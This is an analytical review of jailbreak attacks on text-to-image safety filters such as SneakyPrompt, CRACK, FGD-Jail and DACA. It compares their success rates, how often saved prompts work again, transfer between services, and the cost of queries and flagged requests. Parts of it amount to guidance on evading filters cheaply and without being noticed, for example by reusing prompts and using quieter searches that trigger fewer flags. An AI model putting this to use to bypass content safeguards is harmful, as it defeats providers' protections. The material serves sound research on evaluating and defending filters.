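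Against DALL·E 2, SneakyPrompt got past the filter 57.15% of the time and averaged 24.49 queries. If that average includes failed searches, each success took about 43 queries. The standard deviation was 20.85 queries, so some searches finished almost at once and others ran close to the limit. Against the same service, TextBugger succeeded only 1% of the time and five other methods never succeeded. OpenAI has since shut down DALL·E 2.

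### CRACK's six queries

Wen and colleagues report a much lower query count for CRACK, the attack that uses local checks to guess which filter is blocking a prompt. They report six queries per prompt on Stable Diffusion 1.4, compared with up to 39.96 for SneakyPrompt and 29.55 for JailFuzzer, another attack guided by the target's replies.

The six may not be queries in the same sense. Wen and colleagues define the measure as queries to the image model, but they explain the six by saying that CRACK runs three rounds, and that in each round one of the attacker's programs assesses the prompt's risk and another scores its progress. If the six are those assessments, a provider might see a different number of requests, possibly fewer. The figure for SneakyPrompt also comes from a harder test than the 9.51 in Yang and colleagues' paper, because Wen and colleagues added further filters to Stable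 Diffusion's own. The comparison suggests that CRACK needs few queries, but it doesn't establish that CRACK sends a service only a sixth as many requests as SneakyPrompt.

The same paper has better evidence on how much feedback helps, from an experiment in which Wen and colleagues removed parts of CRACK. Against their filter that checks text and image together, the full system succeeded 83.01% of the time on one prompt set. The program that rewrites prompts succeeded 60.12% of the time with no feedback, but only 44.15% of the time when it received the progress score without a diagnosis of which filter was blocking it. Wen and colleagues take this as evidence that the diagnosis is essential. It may also mean that a score alone can steer a search in the wrong direction.

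The size of the gain is less certain on another prompt set, where the rate without feedback was 55.12%. The full system's rate is 76.35% in the paper's table but 66.35% in its text, so feedback added either about 21 or about 11 percentage points.

On DALL·E 3, whose filters OpenAI never fully disclosed, CRACK's one-time success rates were 43.57%, 49.02% and 39.01% on three prompt sets. The best rival on each set reached 25% or 26%. A prompt counted as a success only if it passed the filters and a classifier found the picture unsafe. These rates also come from a service that has since closed. The 99.63% in Wen and colleagues' abstract is instead a reuse rate, measured on Stable Diffusion.

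### Building prompts on surrogate models

The FGD-Jail attack works without any replies from the service. In a paper from August 2026, Li and colleagues tested it on 150 prompts, of which 120 were sexual and 30 covered violence, politics, racial discrimination and false depictions. They built six test pipelines by putting each of two text filters in front of each of three versions of Stable Diffusion. On average, 62.3% of the finished prompts passed the text filter. The attack succeeded for 29.2% of the prompts when the pictures were checked with the image classifier MHSC, and for 33.3% when they were checked with another classifier, Q16.

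Those averages count a prompt as successful if at least one of four pictures is unsafe. With a single picture per prompt, they drop to 23.6% and 26.0%. Results also varied widely between pipelines. By MHSC's verdicts, the four-picture rate ranged from 14.0% on the strongest pipeline to 50.0% on the weakest. None of the six pipelines had an image filter, so the averages measure only how well the prompts get past a text filter and still produce the intended picture.

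Li and colleagues tested whether FGD-Jail needs both of its surrogate filters, a trained classifier and a language model. With only the classifier, 45.3% of prompts passed, and with only the language model, 54.7% did. Using both raised the pass rate to 62.3%, but the success rate measured by MHSC was about the same, at 29.2% with both and 29.7% with the language model alone. Using both mainly made results more consistent across filter types. On one of the generators, each surrogate alone worked well against a filter of its own type but poorly against the other type.

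Li and colleagues also tested prompts on OpenAI's commercial model gpt-image-2. About 93% of FGD-Jail's prompts returned a picture, and 22.2% produced an unsafe one on the first try, whether measured with the MHSC or the Q16 classifier. With four pictures per prompt, the rate was 26.7% using MHSC and 40.0% using Q16. FGD-Jail outperformed five older attacks on both classifiers' measurements.

The lead is less certain than it looks because the test was small. Every percentage is a multiple of 1/45, so the sample was probably 45 prompts. If so, the leading attack succeeded with 12 prompts (26.7%) and the runner-up with 9 (20.0%). Under Q16's labels, the counts were 18 and 16. The 95% confidence interval for 12 successes out of 45 is roughly 16% to 41%. The result is decent evidence that prompts built without contacting the service could work on a 2026 commercial model, but weak evidence about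 which attack builds them best.

PromptTune falls between guided search and surrogates. It trains a language model to rewrite requests, and the trained model then needs only one attempt for each new request. Jiang and colleagues, who developed the attack, call this query-free, but two of its three variants learn from a protected image model's earlier replies. The training set has 66,000 examples, each comparing two rewritten prompts, which implies about 132,000 requests before the attack begins. The researchers sent these to an open model, where requests weren't counted. On a commercial service, the same training would be one of the longest searches in this literature, and it would be worthwhile only for someone who wanted a great many prompts.

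### Rewording by hand

Anyone with an account and some patience can look for working prompts by rewording a request. *Low-Effort Jailbreak Attacks Against Text-to-Image Safety Filters* (Mustafa, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports that rewording with no technical skill produced restricted pictures in 49% to 74% of attempts on Gemini, Sora, Grok and Qwen, depending on the service and the style of rewording.

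Handwritten prompts had done much worse in Yang and colleagues' tests, where ready-made prompts from two earlier studies never got past DALL·E 2. But their writers had worked on Stable Diffusion and similar open models, so that test measured whether old prompts transfer to a new target. Mustafa and colleagues instead wrote prompts for the services they were testing. A person who can see the replies and adjust the wording is also running a slow guided search.

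### Why the published rates can't be ranked

Taken at face value, these figures suggest that rewording by hand beats a carefully engineered zero-query attack by a wide margin. They can't support that conclusion, because the tests differ in almost every respect. SneakyPrompt shows how much this matters, since three groups have measured its one-time success:

| Who measured SneakyPrompt | Target | What counted as success | Rate |
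|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Stable Diffusion with its own filter | Passing the filter | 100% |
| Yang and colleagues | DALL·E 2 (now closed) | Passing the filter | 57.15% |
| Wen and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 1.4 with an added text-and-image filter | Passing, and an unsafe picture by Q16 | 46.64% |
| Wen and colleagues | DALL·E 3 (now closed) | Passing, and an unsafe picture by Q16 | 25.69% |
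| Li and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 1.5 behind a text classifier | Passing, and an unsafe picture by MHSC | 13.33% |
| Li and colleagues | gpt-image-2 | Passing, and an unsafe picture by MHSC | 8.89% |

SneakyPrompt's reported success rate varies widely, from very high in one paper to very low in another. Filters have improved since 2023, which may explain part of the decline. Part of it probably also comes from who ran the test. Each group in the table built its own attack and found that it did best overall. Researchers spend more time tuning their own method than a rival's, even when they try to be fair.

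#### Prompt sets

Some forbidden requests produce forbidden pictures much more often than others. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-RiskyPrompt*, generated pictures from six published prompt sets and measured the share that were risky. The share was 32% for I2P, a widely used collection of real users' prompts, 45.5% to 55.1% for four other existing sets, and 74.1% for the set they built themselves. Their own set had an advantage because they had already discarded prompts that failed to produce the intended content on two modern generators.

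In Wen and colleagues' results, CRACK reached a 99.30% success rate on I2P against a word list combined with Stable Diffusion's own filter. That is surprising, because fewer than a third of the pictures from I2P prompts were risky in Zhang and colleagues' test. Wen and colleagues may have selected more explicit prompts from the set, their classifier may have flagged more pictures, or CRACK may have made mild requests more explicit. Any of these would make the 99.30% hard to compare with a rate from another prompt set.

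#### Denominators

Researchers also calculate success rates differently. Yang and colleagues count prompts that pass, Wen and colleagues count prompts that pass and produce an unsafe picture, and Li and colleagues report both measures separately. On gpt-image-2, the choice of measure could reverse a ranking of attacks. Every prompt from the MMA-Diffusion attack returned a picture, but MHSC classified none of the first pictures as unsafe.

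The success rate also depends on the number of pictures generated per prompt. Li and colleagues generate one or four, Zhang and colleagues generate two, and both count a prompt as successful if at least one picture is unsafe. Mustafa and colleagues report 150 attempts for each style of rewording, but several of their rates, such as 62.33%, can't come from 150 yes-or-no outcomes. Those rates must be averages or be based on a different total.

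#### Automatic judges

Researchers mostly use classifiers to judge the pictures, to avoid looking at thousands of disturbing images themselves, but the classifiers disagree. Li and colleagues tested SneakyPrompt's prompts on gpt-image-2 with one picture per prompt and with four. With four, the success rate rose from 8.89% to 11.11% when measured with MHSC, and from 4.44% to 33.33% (from 2 to 15 of 45 prompts) when measured with Q16.

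A judge's errors do the most damage where real success is rare. Let t be the true success rate, s the share of forbidden pictures that the judge recognises, and f the share of harmless pictures that it wrongly flags. The measured rate is then

measured rate = s·t + f·(1 − t)

Zhang and colleagues report 91.8% accuracy for their judge, a language model that takes images as input and is told what to look for. Suppose it is equally accurate on successful and failed attacks, so it counts 91.8% of successes (s = 0.918) and 8.2% of failures (f = 0.082) as successes. If an attack truly succeeds half the time, the errors cancel out and the measured rate is 50%. If it truly succeeds 5% of the time, the measured rate is about 12%, more than double the true rate. Attacks on well-defended commercial services are more likely to resemble the second case.

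Counting a prompt as successful if any of its pictures is flagged increases the effect of the judge's errors. If a judge wrongly flags 5% of harmless pictures and each prompt produces four, an attack that never works will still appear to succeed on about 19% of prompts (1 − 0.95⁴).

A judge's rules may also differ from the service's. Q16 flags a broad range of inappropriate content, some of which a provider's policy may allow. If a service permits a battle scene and Q16 flags it, the researchers record a successful attack even though no filter has failed. This mismatch, along with differences in prompts and model version, may help explain why Li and colleagues' rates on gpt-image-2 are so much higher than the roughly 1% that OpenAI reported for a later model. Mustafa and colleagues relied on existing classifiers and their own inspection of the pictures, and they acknowledge that neither may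 match a provider's policy or the judgement of ordinary people.

#### Service versions

Providers can change the model or filters behind a product name at any time. Mustafa and colleagues list their results under "Gemini", "SORA", "Grok" and "Qwen", and Wen and colleagues name one of their targets only as "Midjourney". xAI restricted Grok in January 2026, for example, so tests run in December 2025 and February 2026 could have met different filters. Without a version or a date, readers can't tell whether two success rates differ because the attacks differ or because the service changed.

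### What a common test changes

Zhang and colleagues removed several of these differences by testing five attacks on one generator, Stable Diffusion 1.4, with the same set of prompts and the same judge. The 6,432 prompts cover 14 categories, including sexual content, violence, drug crime, copied logos and political figures. People checked the categories and confirmed that the prompts produced the intended content. The researchers tested the generator with each of four filters separately, then with all four together.

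They first measured how often the plain prompts succeeded, with no attack at all:

| Filter | Prompts that still gave a risky picture |
|---|---|
| None | 79.0% |
| Word list | 11.9% |
| Text classifier | 17.0% |
| Image classifier for sexual content | 66.2% |
| Q16 used as an image filter | 51.0% |
| All four | 8.9% |

Studies of attacks often leave out this baseline, the success rate of plain requests, which can make an attack look more effective than it is. An attack that succeeded 70% of the time against the image classifier would barely improve on plain requests, which succeeded 66.2% of the time. The baseline also depends heavily on the subject. The same classifier let through 17.2% of explicit sexual prompts and 91.2% of prompts for political figures, so it could look strong or almost worthless depending on which prompts a study used. The word list's good result probably overstates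 how well it works, since Zhang and colleagues wrote the list to cover the categories in their test.

When the researchers added the attacks, no method worked best against every filter. MMA-Diffusion did well against the word list but came last against the text classifier. Attacks that use a language model to write their prompts did better against the classifier, especially MJA, which some of the same researchers had developed. All five attacks had higher success rates against the image filters, where the baseline was already high. With all four filters in place, the attacks still succeeded sometimes, but less often.

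Li and colleagues' six pipelines show a similar reversal. They describe their language-model filter as consistently harder to pass than their text classifier. This was true for FGD-Jail, but only 2.67% of MMA-Diffusion's prompts passed the text classifier, while 32.0% passed the language model. On one pipeline with the language-model filter, MMA-Diffusion succeeded more often than FGD-Jail when each prompt got a single picture, by 30.0% to 26.0% as measured with MHSC.

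A common test can therefore rank attacks, but the ranking applies only to the filter tested. Zhang and colleagues tested five attacks on an old open model with public filters, so their results don't show which would do best against a current commercial service. An attacker who doesn't know which filters a service uses can't rely on a published ranking and may have to try several methods.

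## How often does a prompt that worked once work again?

An attacker can save a working prompt and send it again. Yang and colleagues call this a reuse attack, even if someone else found the prompt. In what they call a one-time attack, the attacker searches for a new prompt for each use. The first version of the SneakyPrompt paper presents the two as equally realistic. The final version makes reuse the default, partly because earlier researchers had also published prompts for later use.

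Because image generators involve randomness, a saved prompt may fail the next time. How likely that is depends mainly on what the filter examines.

### Why the same prompt can get a different answer

A deterministic filter always gives the same output for the same input. The cat-free service's list of banned words is deterministic, so a prompt that passes today will pass tomorrow unless the provider edits the list. A trained text classifier normally behaves the same way, because its weights stay fixed between updates.

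Even a deterministic image filter can give different results for the same prompt, because each new seed produces a different image.

Yang and colleagues measured how narrowly their prompts passed. They rescaled each filter's output to a score from 0 to 1 and counted anything above 0.5 as forbidden. SneakyPrompt's prompts averaged 0.482 on the text classifier, 0.441 on Stable Diffusion's own filter, and 0.411 and 0.473 on two image classifiers. All four are fairly close to the threshold. This doesn't affect reuse on the text classifier, because the same words get the same score every time. On the other three, a slightly clearer picture can push the score above 0.5.

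A text filter built on a language model may block a prompt that it passed before, because the model's output varies from run to run. Deng and Chen (2023), in *Harnessing LLM to Attack LLM-Guarded Text-to-Image Models*, expected some reused prompts to fail on DALL·E 3 for this reason.

### The measured rates

The table compares SneakyPrompt's results with those Wen and colleagues reported for CRACK. SneakyPrompt's figures are the same in both versions of its paper. The last column is the product of the two rates.

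| Attack and target | One-time rate | Reuse rate | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| SneakyPrompt, list of banned words | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| SneakyPrompt, text classifier | 78.84% | 100% | 78.84% |
| SneakyPrompt, Stable Diffusion's own filter | 100% | 69.35% | 69.35% |
| SneakyPrompt, image classifier | 100% | 71.52% | 71.52% |
| SneakyPrompt, CLIP-based image classifier | 100% | 69.71% | 69.71% |
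| SneakyPrompt, cat-and-dog image classifier | 99.43% | 59.25% | 58.91% |
| SneakyPrompt, DALL·E 2 | 57.15% | 100% | 57.15% |
| CRACK, DALL·E 3, I2P prompts | 43.57% | 23.01% | 10.03% |
| CRACK, DALL·E 3, UnsafeDiff prompts | 49.02% | 21.66% | 10.62% |
| CRACK, DALL·E 3, NSFW-200 prompts | 39.01% | 25.16% | 9.81% |

The one-time rate covers all the forbidden requests the attacker started with, while the reuse rate covers only prompts that have already worked. On DALL·E 2, an attacker who started with 100 forbidden requests would have found working prompts for about 57 of them, and all 57 would have passed again. The rate rises from 57% to 100% because the 43 failures drop out of the count, not because the filter became weaker. Multiplying the two rates includes those failures again, and estimates the share of the original requests for which the attacker finds a prompt that also works on a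 given resubmission.

The first version of the SneakyPrompt paper uses a per-query definition, which would suit the reuse column, where each attempt is one query, but doesn't fit the one-time column. The final version defines the reuse rate separately, as the fraction of reuses that pass the filter.

SneakyPrompt's results fit the mechanism well. Both text filters let every saved prompt through again, while the image filters blocked between 28% and 41% of them. The cat-and-dog classifier, the nearest real counterpart to the cat-free service, blocked the most. When Yang and colleagues repeated the tests with an extra filter that rejects non-English words, saved prompts still passed the text filters every time and passed the image filters between 56.16% and 67.36% of the time.

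The 100% for DALL·E 2 suggests that its text filters did most of the blocking. Villa and colleagues later inferred that DALL·E 2 also had an image filter. If so, that filter rarely blocked the pictures that SneakyPrompt's prompts produced.

#### Passing again with a worse picture

Yang and colleagues' reuse rate measures only whether the prompt passes. To evaluate the pictures, they compared SneakyPrompt's output with a large set of real sensitive images using the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which measures how much two collections of images differ. For reference, pictures that Stable Diffusion made from the plain forbidden requests scored 113.20, and unrelated pictures of cats and dogs scored 299.06.

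With the list of banned words, SneakyPrompt's pictures scored 129.15 in one-time attacks and 157.57 on reuse. On DALL·E 2, the score rose from 187.26 to 243.25, which is closer to the cats and dogs than to the intended pictures. Part of that distance may come from DALL·E 2's drawing style, since a different generator made the reference pictures, but style can't explain the increase on reuse.

The search probably explains much of the difference. SneakyPrompt is designed to stop when it gets a picture that closely matches the request, so the first picture is usually a better match than the same prompt produces on reuse. Yang and colleagues say that DALL·E 2 kept producing forbidden images on reuse. The distances don't contradict that, but they suggest that a 100% pass rate overstates how often the attacker got what they wanted.

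#### Good searches and reusable prompts

A high one-time rate is a poor guide to the reuse rate. Against Stable Diffusion's own filter, SneakyPrompt, brute force and TextBugger all had one-time rates of 100%, but their reuse rates were 69.35%, 61.35% and 38.65%. TextFooler fell from 99.20% to 29.01%. Yang and colleagues explain that older attacks on text classifiers change the prompt so little that a new seed often undoes the effect. Brute force does not use the service's replies, yet its reuse rate was close to SneakyPrompt's. Learning from feedback therefore seems to have saved queries more than it improved the final prompts.

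Reuse also trades off against accuracy. When Yang and colleagues required the picture to match the forbidden request more closely, the one-time rate stayed the same but the reuse rate fell, because the filter more easily detects pictures that show the forbidden subject clearly. The SneakyPrompt variant that scores its candidates locally sent the fewest queries, but its prompts passed again only 55.25% of the time.

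The two versions of the paper give different reuse rates for prompts that people wrote by hand in an earlier study. The first version lists a one-time rate of 33.30% and a reuse rate of 23.51%. The final version lists 33.30% as the reuse rate, so the old one-time figure may be in the wrong column.

#### CRACK's lower rates

On DALL·E 3, fewer than a quarter of CRACK's successful prompts worked again on the first two prompt sets, and about a quarter did on the third. Wen and colleagues used a stricter test than Yang and colleagues, because a classifier also has to label the new picture unsafe.

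The classifier's mistakes can lower the measured reuse rate further. Suppose 100 of 1,000 prompts always produce a forbidden picture and the other 900 never do. The classifier flags every forbidden picture, but also flags 5% of the harmless ones at random. In the first round, 145 prompts are counted as successes, 45 of them false alarms. When the attacker resubmits those 145, the 100 working prompts succeed again, but only about two of the false alarms are flagged again. The measured reuse rate is about 70%, although every prompt that really worked does so every time.

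Wen and colleagues' text and table also disagree in places, and where they do, the figures above follow the table. In the text, they attribute the 23.01% to NudeNet, a nudity detector, but in the table they list it under Q16, the broader classifier. For one of the image filters on Stable Diffusion, the one-time rate is 64.25% in the text and 74.25% in the table. They also write that every attack had a high reuse rate against text filters, but in the table JailFuzzer's reuse rates against a word-list filter are 33.63% and 10.03% on two prompt sets.

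Wen and colleagues' results on Stable Diffusion are also surprisingly high. CRACK's reuse rate on I2P prompts was 97.36% with both the word list and Stable Diffusion's own filter on, while SneakyPrompt's was only 69.35% with Stable Diffusion's filter alone. Adding a filter can't make a given prompt more likely to pass, so the difference must come from the prompts or from how the two groups ran their tests.

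### What reuse rate should one expect?

Some of this can be worked out without knowing anything about a particular filter. Suppose that each prompt has its own fixed probability p of succeeding whenever someone sends it. If an attacker sends N different prompts once each, the expected number of successes is N times the mean of p. The chance that a given prompt succeeds on two separate tries is p × p, so the expected number that succeed both times is N times the mean of p². Dividing the second number by the first gives

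expected reuse rate = (mean of p²) / (mean of p)

With enough prompts, the measured reuse rate should be close to this. In the three cases below, half of all first attempts succeed:

| How the prompts differ | Mean of p | Mean of p² | Expected reuse rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half always work and half never do | 0.5 | 0.50 | 100% |
| Every prompt works half the time | 0.5 | 0.25 | 50% |
| Half work 90% of the time and half work 10% | 0.5 | 0.41 | 82% |

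In the third case, an attacker with 100 prompts has 50 good ones and 50 poor ones. The first time, 45 of the good prompts and 5 of the poor ones succeed. The attacker saves those 50 and sends them again. On average, 40.5 of the 45 good prompts and 0.5 of the 5 poor ones succeed again, which makes 41 out of 50, or 82%. This is higher than the first round's 50% because the first round removed most of the poor prompts.

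Requiring a second success filters out more of the unreliable prompts. Among prompts that worked twice, the expected success rate on a third attempt is the mean of p³ divided by the mean of p², which is 89% in the same example. A prompt with a longer record of success is therefore more likely to work again.

The formula can also be written as

expected reuse rate = m + (variance of p) / m

where m is the mean of p. A variance can't be negative, so the expected reuse rate can't be lower than m. SneakyPrompt's drop from 100% to 69.35% and CRACK's from 43.57% to 23.01% seem to break this rule. They don't, because neither attack sends just one prompt for each target. A search can try many candidates and report a success if any of them works, so its one-time rate isn't m.

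Suppose that a search tries up to n independent candidates for each target and stops at the first success. Its one-time rate is then

1 − (1 − m)ⁿ

while the expected reuse rate of the prompts it finds is still the mean of p² divided by m. Take a case where one candidate in seven works 70% of the time and the rest never work. Then m is 0.1. A search with a limit of 60 queries succeeds for 99.8% of targets, after about ten queries on average, and its prompts work again 70% of the time. That is close to what SneakyPrompt achieved against Stable Diffusion's own filter. The match doesn't show that SneakyPrompt's candidates really behave this way, since its search learns as it goes and its candidates aren't independent. It does show that a reuse rate far below the one-time rate needs no change in the service.

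The derivation assumes that attempts are independent and that the filter stays the same. The first assumption fails if the service remembers rejected prompts or becomes stricter with an account after several refusals, and the second fails if the service updates the filter. In the simplest case, a deterministic text filter works alone, so every p is 0 or 1 and the expected reuse rate is 100%.

### Results for individual prompts

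An average reuse rate of 69% could mean that every saved prompt works 69% of the time, or that most nearly always work and the others succeeded once by luck. An attacker would much prefer the second, because a few more tries would show which prompts to keep. Telling the two apart requires trying each prompt repeatedly.

Deng and Chen tested reused prompts on DALL·E 3. Their attack, DACA, uses a language model to reword forbidden requests without contacting the service. They tested 3,600 prompts written with six language models, then chose 180 that had given good pictures and sent each ten more times. Half of the 180 passed all ten times, and every one passed at least six times.

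A prompt that passes ten times out of ten may still fail sometimes. One with a true pass rate of 74% would get a perfect score in about one of every 20 ten-try tests. Averaged over the six language models, the reuse rate was about 91%. If all 180 prompts had a true pass rate of exactly 91%, about 38% of them would have had perfect scores by chance, and one or two would probably have scored as low as six. The actual scores are only slightly more uneven, so most of the saved prompts were probably about equally reliable, with few lucky ones among them.

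Before the selection, the prompts varied much more in how often they passed. The average one-time rate over the six language models was about 64%. That average and the 91% reuse rate would fit if about 70% of the prompts passed nine times in ten and the rest almost never passed. The fit is only rough, because Deng and Chen chose their prompts for picture quality instead of taking a random sample of those that had passed.

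A language model's one-time rate was also a poor guide to how reusable its prompts were. Prompts from Qwen-14B, a small model, had the lowest one-time rate, at 46.8%, but those that succeeded passed again 95% of the time. GPT-4's prompts had a one-time rate of 74.8% and a reuse rate of 83%. DALL·E 3 filtered sexual content most strictly, which cut Qwen-14B's one-time rate to 23%, but the prompts that got through still passed again 95% of the time.

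Deng and Chen also tested Midjourney V6, where the one-time rate was 64% and the reuse rate was 84%. They reused only five prompts there, ten times each, with four pictures per request, for a total of 200 pictures. But the four pictures in a request share the same prompt check, and five prompts are too few to show how much reliability varies.

When Wen and colleagues ran DACA on DALL·E 3 themselves, its reuse rate was between 5.13% and 8.63%, compared with 78% to 98% in Deng and Chen's paper. The definition of success probably explains much of the gap, since Deng and Chen count prompts that pass the filter and Wen and colleagues count unsafe pictures. Deng and Chen also raised their rate by choosing prompts with good pictures, and OpenAI may have changed DALL·E 3 between the two tests. Neither range is a good general estimate of the reuse rate on DALL·E 3. An attacker who only needs the prompt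 to pass could expect a rate nearer Deng and Chen's, while one who needs a clearly forbidden picture every time could expect a rate nearer Wen and colleagues'.

Another experiment isolates the effect of the seed. In *Prompting4Debugging*, Chin, Jiang and colleagues (2023) searched for prompts that would produce unsafe pictures despite four defences built into versions of Stable Diffusion. These defences steer image generation away from unsafe content instead of blocking requests. The researchers kept the seed fixed during each search, then tried each finished prompt with ten new seeds. Nearly all ten seeds produced unsafe pictures against two of the defences, and more than seven did against the other two.

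So for these prompts, the subject of the picture mostly stayed the same when the seed changed. SneakyPrompt's pictures drifted more, but the two attacks are very different. P4D, the attack by Chin and colleagues, can use internal signals that an outsider lacks, which may lead it to prompts that express the forbidden subject more strongly.

### Another service, or the same one next month

All these reuse rates describe a prompt that goes back to the service where it first worked. Sending it to a different service tests something else, which researchers call transfer. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Optimization and Safety Indicator Injection for Jailbreaking Text-to-Image Models*, define a transfer rate for filters that the attacker didn't use during the search. For each of K such filters, they calculate the share of prompts that pass, and then take the average:

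transfer rate = (1/K) × (share passing filter 1 + … + share passing filter K)

An average like this can be misleading for a service with several filters. Suppose 80 of 100 cat prompts pass one new filter and 20 pass another. The average transfer rate is 50%, but at most 20 prompts can pass both filters, and possibly none do. The rate also includes prompts that pass a filter even if the resulting pictures don't show cats.

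Some results in earlier studies amount to tests of whether prompts transfer from one service to another. Yang and colleagues tested two sets of handwritten prompts that passed Stable Diffusion's own filter 33.30% and 41.17% of the time, according to the final version of their paper, but never got past DALL·E 2.

Two models from the same provider had more in common. Villa and colleagues found that DALL·E 3 accepted 81% of the prompts that DALL·E 2 accepted, and DALL·E 2 accepted 85% of those that DALL·E 3 accepted. The sample was small and the figures count accepted prompts rather than successful attacks, but they suggest that a new model from the same company needn't make most old prompts useless. Even an accepted prompt may achieve less on another generator, as Li and colleagues found when they sent the same prompts to three versions of Stable Diffusion.

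The 81% leaves open how much of the loss came from the change of model. DALL·E 3 sometimes gave different answers to the same prompt, so it might have rejected some of its own earlier acceptances too. A fair test needs a control, in which the researcher sends each prompt again to the service where it first worked. The loss from moving would then show up in the ratio

reuse rate on the new service / reuse rate on the old service

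The same calculation works for updates over time. Suppose the cat-free service lets 70% of saved prompts through again on the day someone finds them, and 35% a month later. The ratio is 0.5, so the update, or whatever else changed, halved the prompts' success rate. Without the same-day test, a researcher would compare 35% with the original 100% and also attribute the failures caused by ordinary randomness to the update.

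A prompt with a high reuse rate can still stop working later. Yang and colleagues say that a prompt will keep passing a text filter only as long as the provider doesn't update the filter. Their prompts pass every time until then, but they averaged 0.482 on the text classifier, which has a threshold of 0.5, so a slightly lower threshold could block many of them at once. Prompts that get past an image filter are less reliable when reused, but a small change in the threshold would probably lower their success rate, not reduce it to zero.

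An update can be harder for an outsider to notice with an image filter than with a deterministic text filter. If an updated text filter blocks a saved prompt that has always passed, the prompt now always fails, and a couple of attempts are enough to see it. With an image filter, the prompt's success rate may only fall from 70% to 50%. Distinguishing those two rates reliably takes about 90 independent attempts before the update and 90 after it.

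## What does each kind of attack cost?

A service may charge for each query, and a blocked query may count against the account that sent it. Attacks that use surrogate models also need a computer to run them, and somebody has to install the software or think up new wordings. A one-time attack requires this spending, risk and work again for every picture, whereas a reuse attack requires most of it only once.

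Local computing is probably a small cost for SneakyPrompt. Yang and colleagues ran all their experiments on two GeForce RTX 3090 gaming graphics cards, which had to run Stable Diffusion as well as the attack. An attacker who targets a commercial service needs less computing power because the provider generates the images. The cost of labour is harder to estimate. Rewording prompts by hand takes a person's attention at every step, while an automated search takes time mainly to set up.

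### Why flagged queries cost more

Most studies of attacks report one total for all queries. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, argue that this total misleads, because a blocked query can lead to a suspended account and an ordinary one can't. They give every query a small base cost and add a much larger cost for each flag:

cost = (all queries × base cost) + (flagged queries × cost of a flag)

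The measured attacks targeted image classifiers, not image generators. The attacker already has a forbidden picture and alters its pixels slightly until the classifier accepts it. In the older of these attacks, the classifier flagged at least half of the queries, and in one attack it flagged 84%.

The eggs in the title come from a puzzle that shows how an attacker can trade one kind of query for the other. Somewhere in a building of 1,000 floors is the highest floor from which an egg can fall without breaking, and the task is to find it. Halving the range with each drop takes the fewest drops but breaks several eggs. Climbing one floor at a time breaks only one egg but takes about 500 drops on average. A compromise is to climb in steps of about 32 floors until an egg breaks, then go back and check single floors. The best strategy depends on the price of an egg:

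| Strategy | Average drops | Eggs broken | Cost if eggs are free | Cost if an egg costs 10 drops | Cost if an egg costs 1,000 drops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the range | 10 | 5 | 10 | 60 | 5,010 |
| Large steps, then single floors | 32 | 2 | 32 | 52 | 2,032 |
| One floor at a time | 500 | 1 | 500 | 510 | 1,500 |

Debenedetti and colleagues redesigned existing attacks to make fewer flagged queries, reducing the number by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3. The largest reduction was for OPT, an old and inefficient attack. The improved OPT made only 1.4 times fewer flagged queries than HopSkipJump, a newer attack.

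Several attacks redesigned to trigger fewer flags needed 350 to 1,420 times as many queries in total. The published figures imply that the redesigned HopSkipJump made more than 3,000 extra queries for each flag it avoided, which makes sense only if a flag is extremely damaging to the attacker.

Another attack, RayS, gave a much better trade. The researchers ran it against a commercial detector of sexual images, using 200 pictures, and compared it with their quieter version. To estimate the number of accounts each version would use up, they borrowed a rule from Facebook, which restricts an account for a day after seven violations:

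| Attack | All queries | Flagged queries | Accounts, at seven flags each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original RayS | 225 | 172 | 25 |
| Quieter RayS | 311 | 79 | 12 |

The quieter version triggers 93 fewer flags than the original but uses 86 more queries. It is therefore better for the attacker once a flag does about as much harm as an extra query, though the original is better if all queries count the same. The account figures are rougher, since a patient attacker could wait out a one-day restriction.

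Unflagged queries matter too, because they can use up more accounts than flagged ones. *Rewriting the Budget* (Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2025) gives an example based on X, where an account can make 2,400 posts a day. In the example, an attack makes a million unflagged queries for every hundred flagged ones. If X suspends an account after ten violations, the hundred flagged queries use up 10 accounts. If the attacker also opens a new account whenever they reach the daily limit, the million unflagged queries use up about 400.

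Salmani and colleagues therefore assign a cost to each kind of query and base the search on the ratio between the two. In the egg puzzle, their method would halve the range if a break cost nothing extra, and would take smaller steps as eggs became more expensive. It lowered total costs by up to 40% in some settings. These tests were also on image classifiers.

The factors from these studies can't be used to estimate how many queries an attack on an image generator needs, because someone rewording a prompt can't adjust it as finely as a pixel, and a prompt that passes may still produce a harmless picture. The same method of accounting does apply to image generators. Debenedetti and colleagues estimated from the rules of Facebook and Twitter that a flag costs 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as an ordinary query. The ratio is probably lower for image generators, because they often charge for each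 picture, while uploading a photograph to a social network is free.

Counting flags can also understate the risk to the attacker. Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, criticise researchers for assuming that attackers can query a system freely and unnoticed. They argue that an attacker's probing looks very different from normal use, so a provider might detect a search from its pattern even if few queries were flagged. Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge that their measure leaves out this kind of monitoring.

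### A simple cost model

Suppose that a search takes Q queries at a price of c each, and that the service flags F of them, each with a penalty k. If every picture needs a new search, then

one-time cost per picture = Qc + Fk

For reuse, let n be the number of pictures the attacker makes by resubmitting one prompt, and r the chance that a resubmission succeeds. Each success takes 1/r attempts on average, and (1 − r)/r of those attempts fail. If every failure is a flagged query, then

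reuse cost per picture = (Qc + Fk)/n + (c + (1 − r)k)/r

The first part spreads the cost of the search over n pictures, and the second is the cost of resubmitting the prompt until it works. The formula ignores the picture the search produced, so it slightly overstates the cost of reuse. The cost of the search can also include computing and labour.

In the simplest case, there is no penalty and we count only queries, so c = 1 and k = 0. SneakyPrompt averaged 24.49 queries on DALL·E 2, where its saved prompts always passed again, so ten pictures from one prompt would take 24.49/10 + 1 = 3.45 queries each. Against Stable Diffusion's own filter, the search averaged 9.51 queries, but the reuse rate was 69.35%, so ten pictures would take 9.51/10 + 1/0.6935 = 2.39 queries each.

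| Target | New search each time | Reuse, n = 10 | Reuse, n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 2 | 24.49 | 3.45 | 1.24 |
| Stable Diffusion's own filter | 9.51 | 2.39 | 1.54 |

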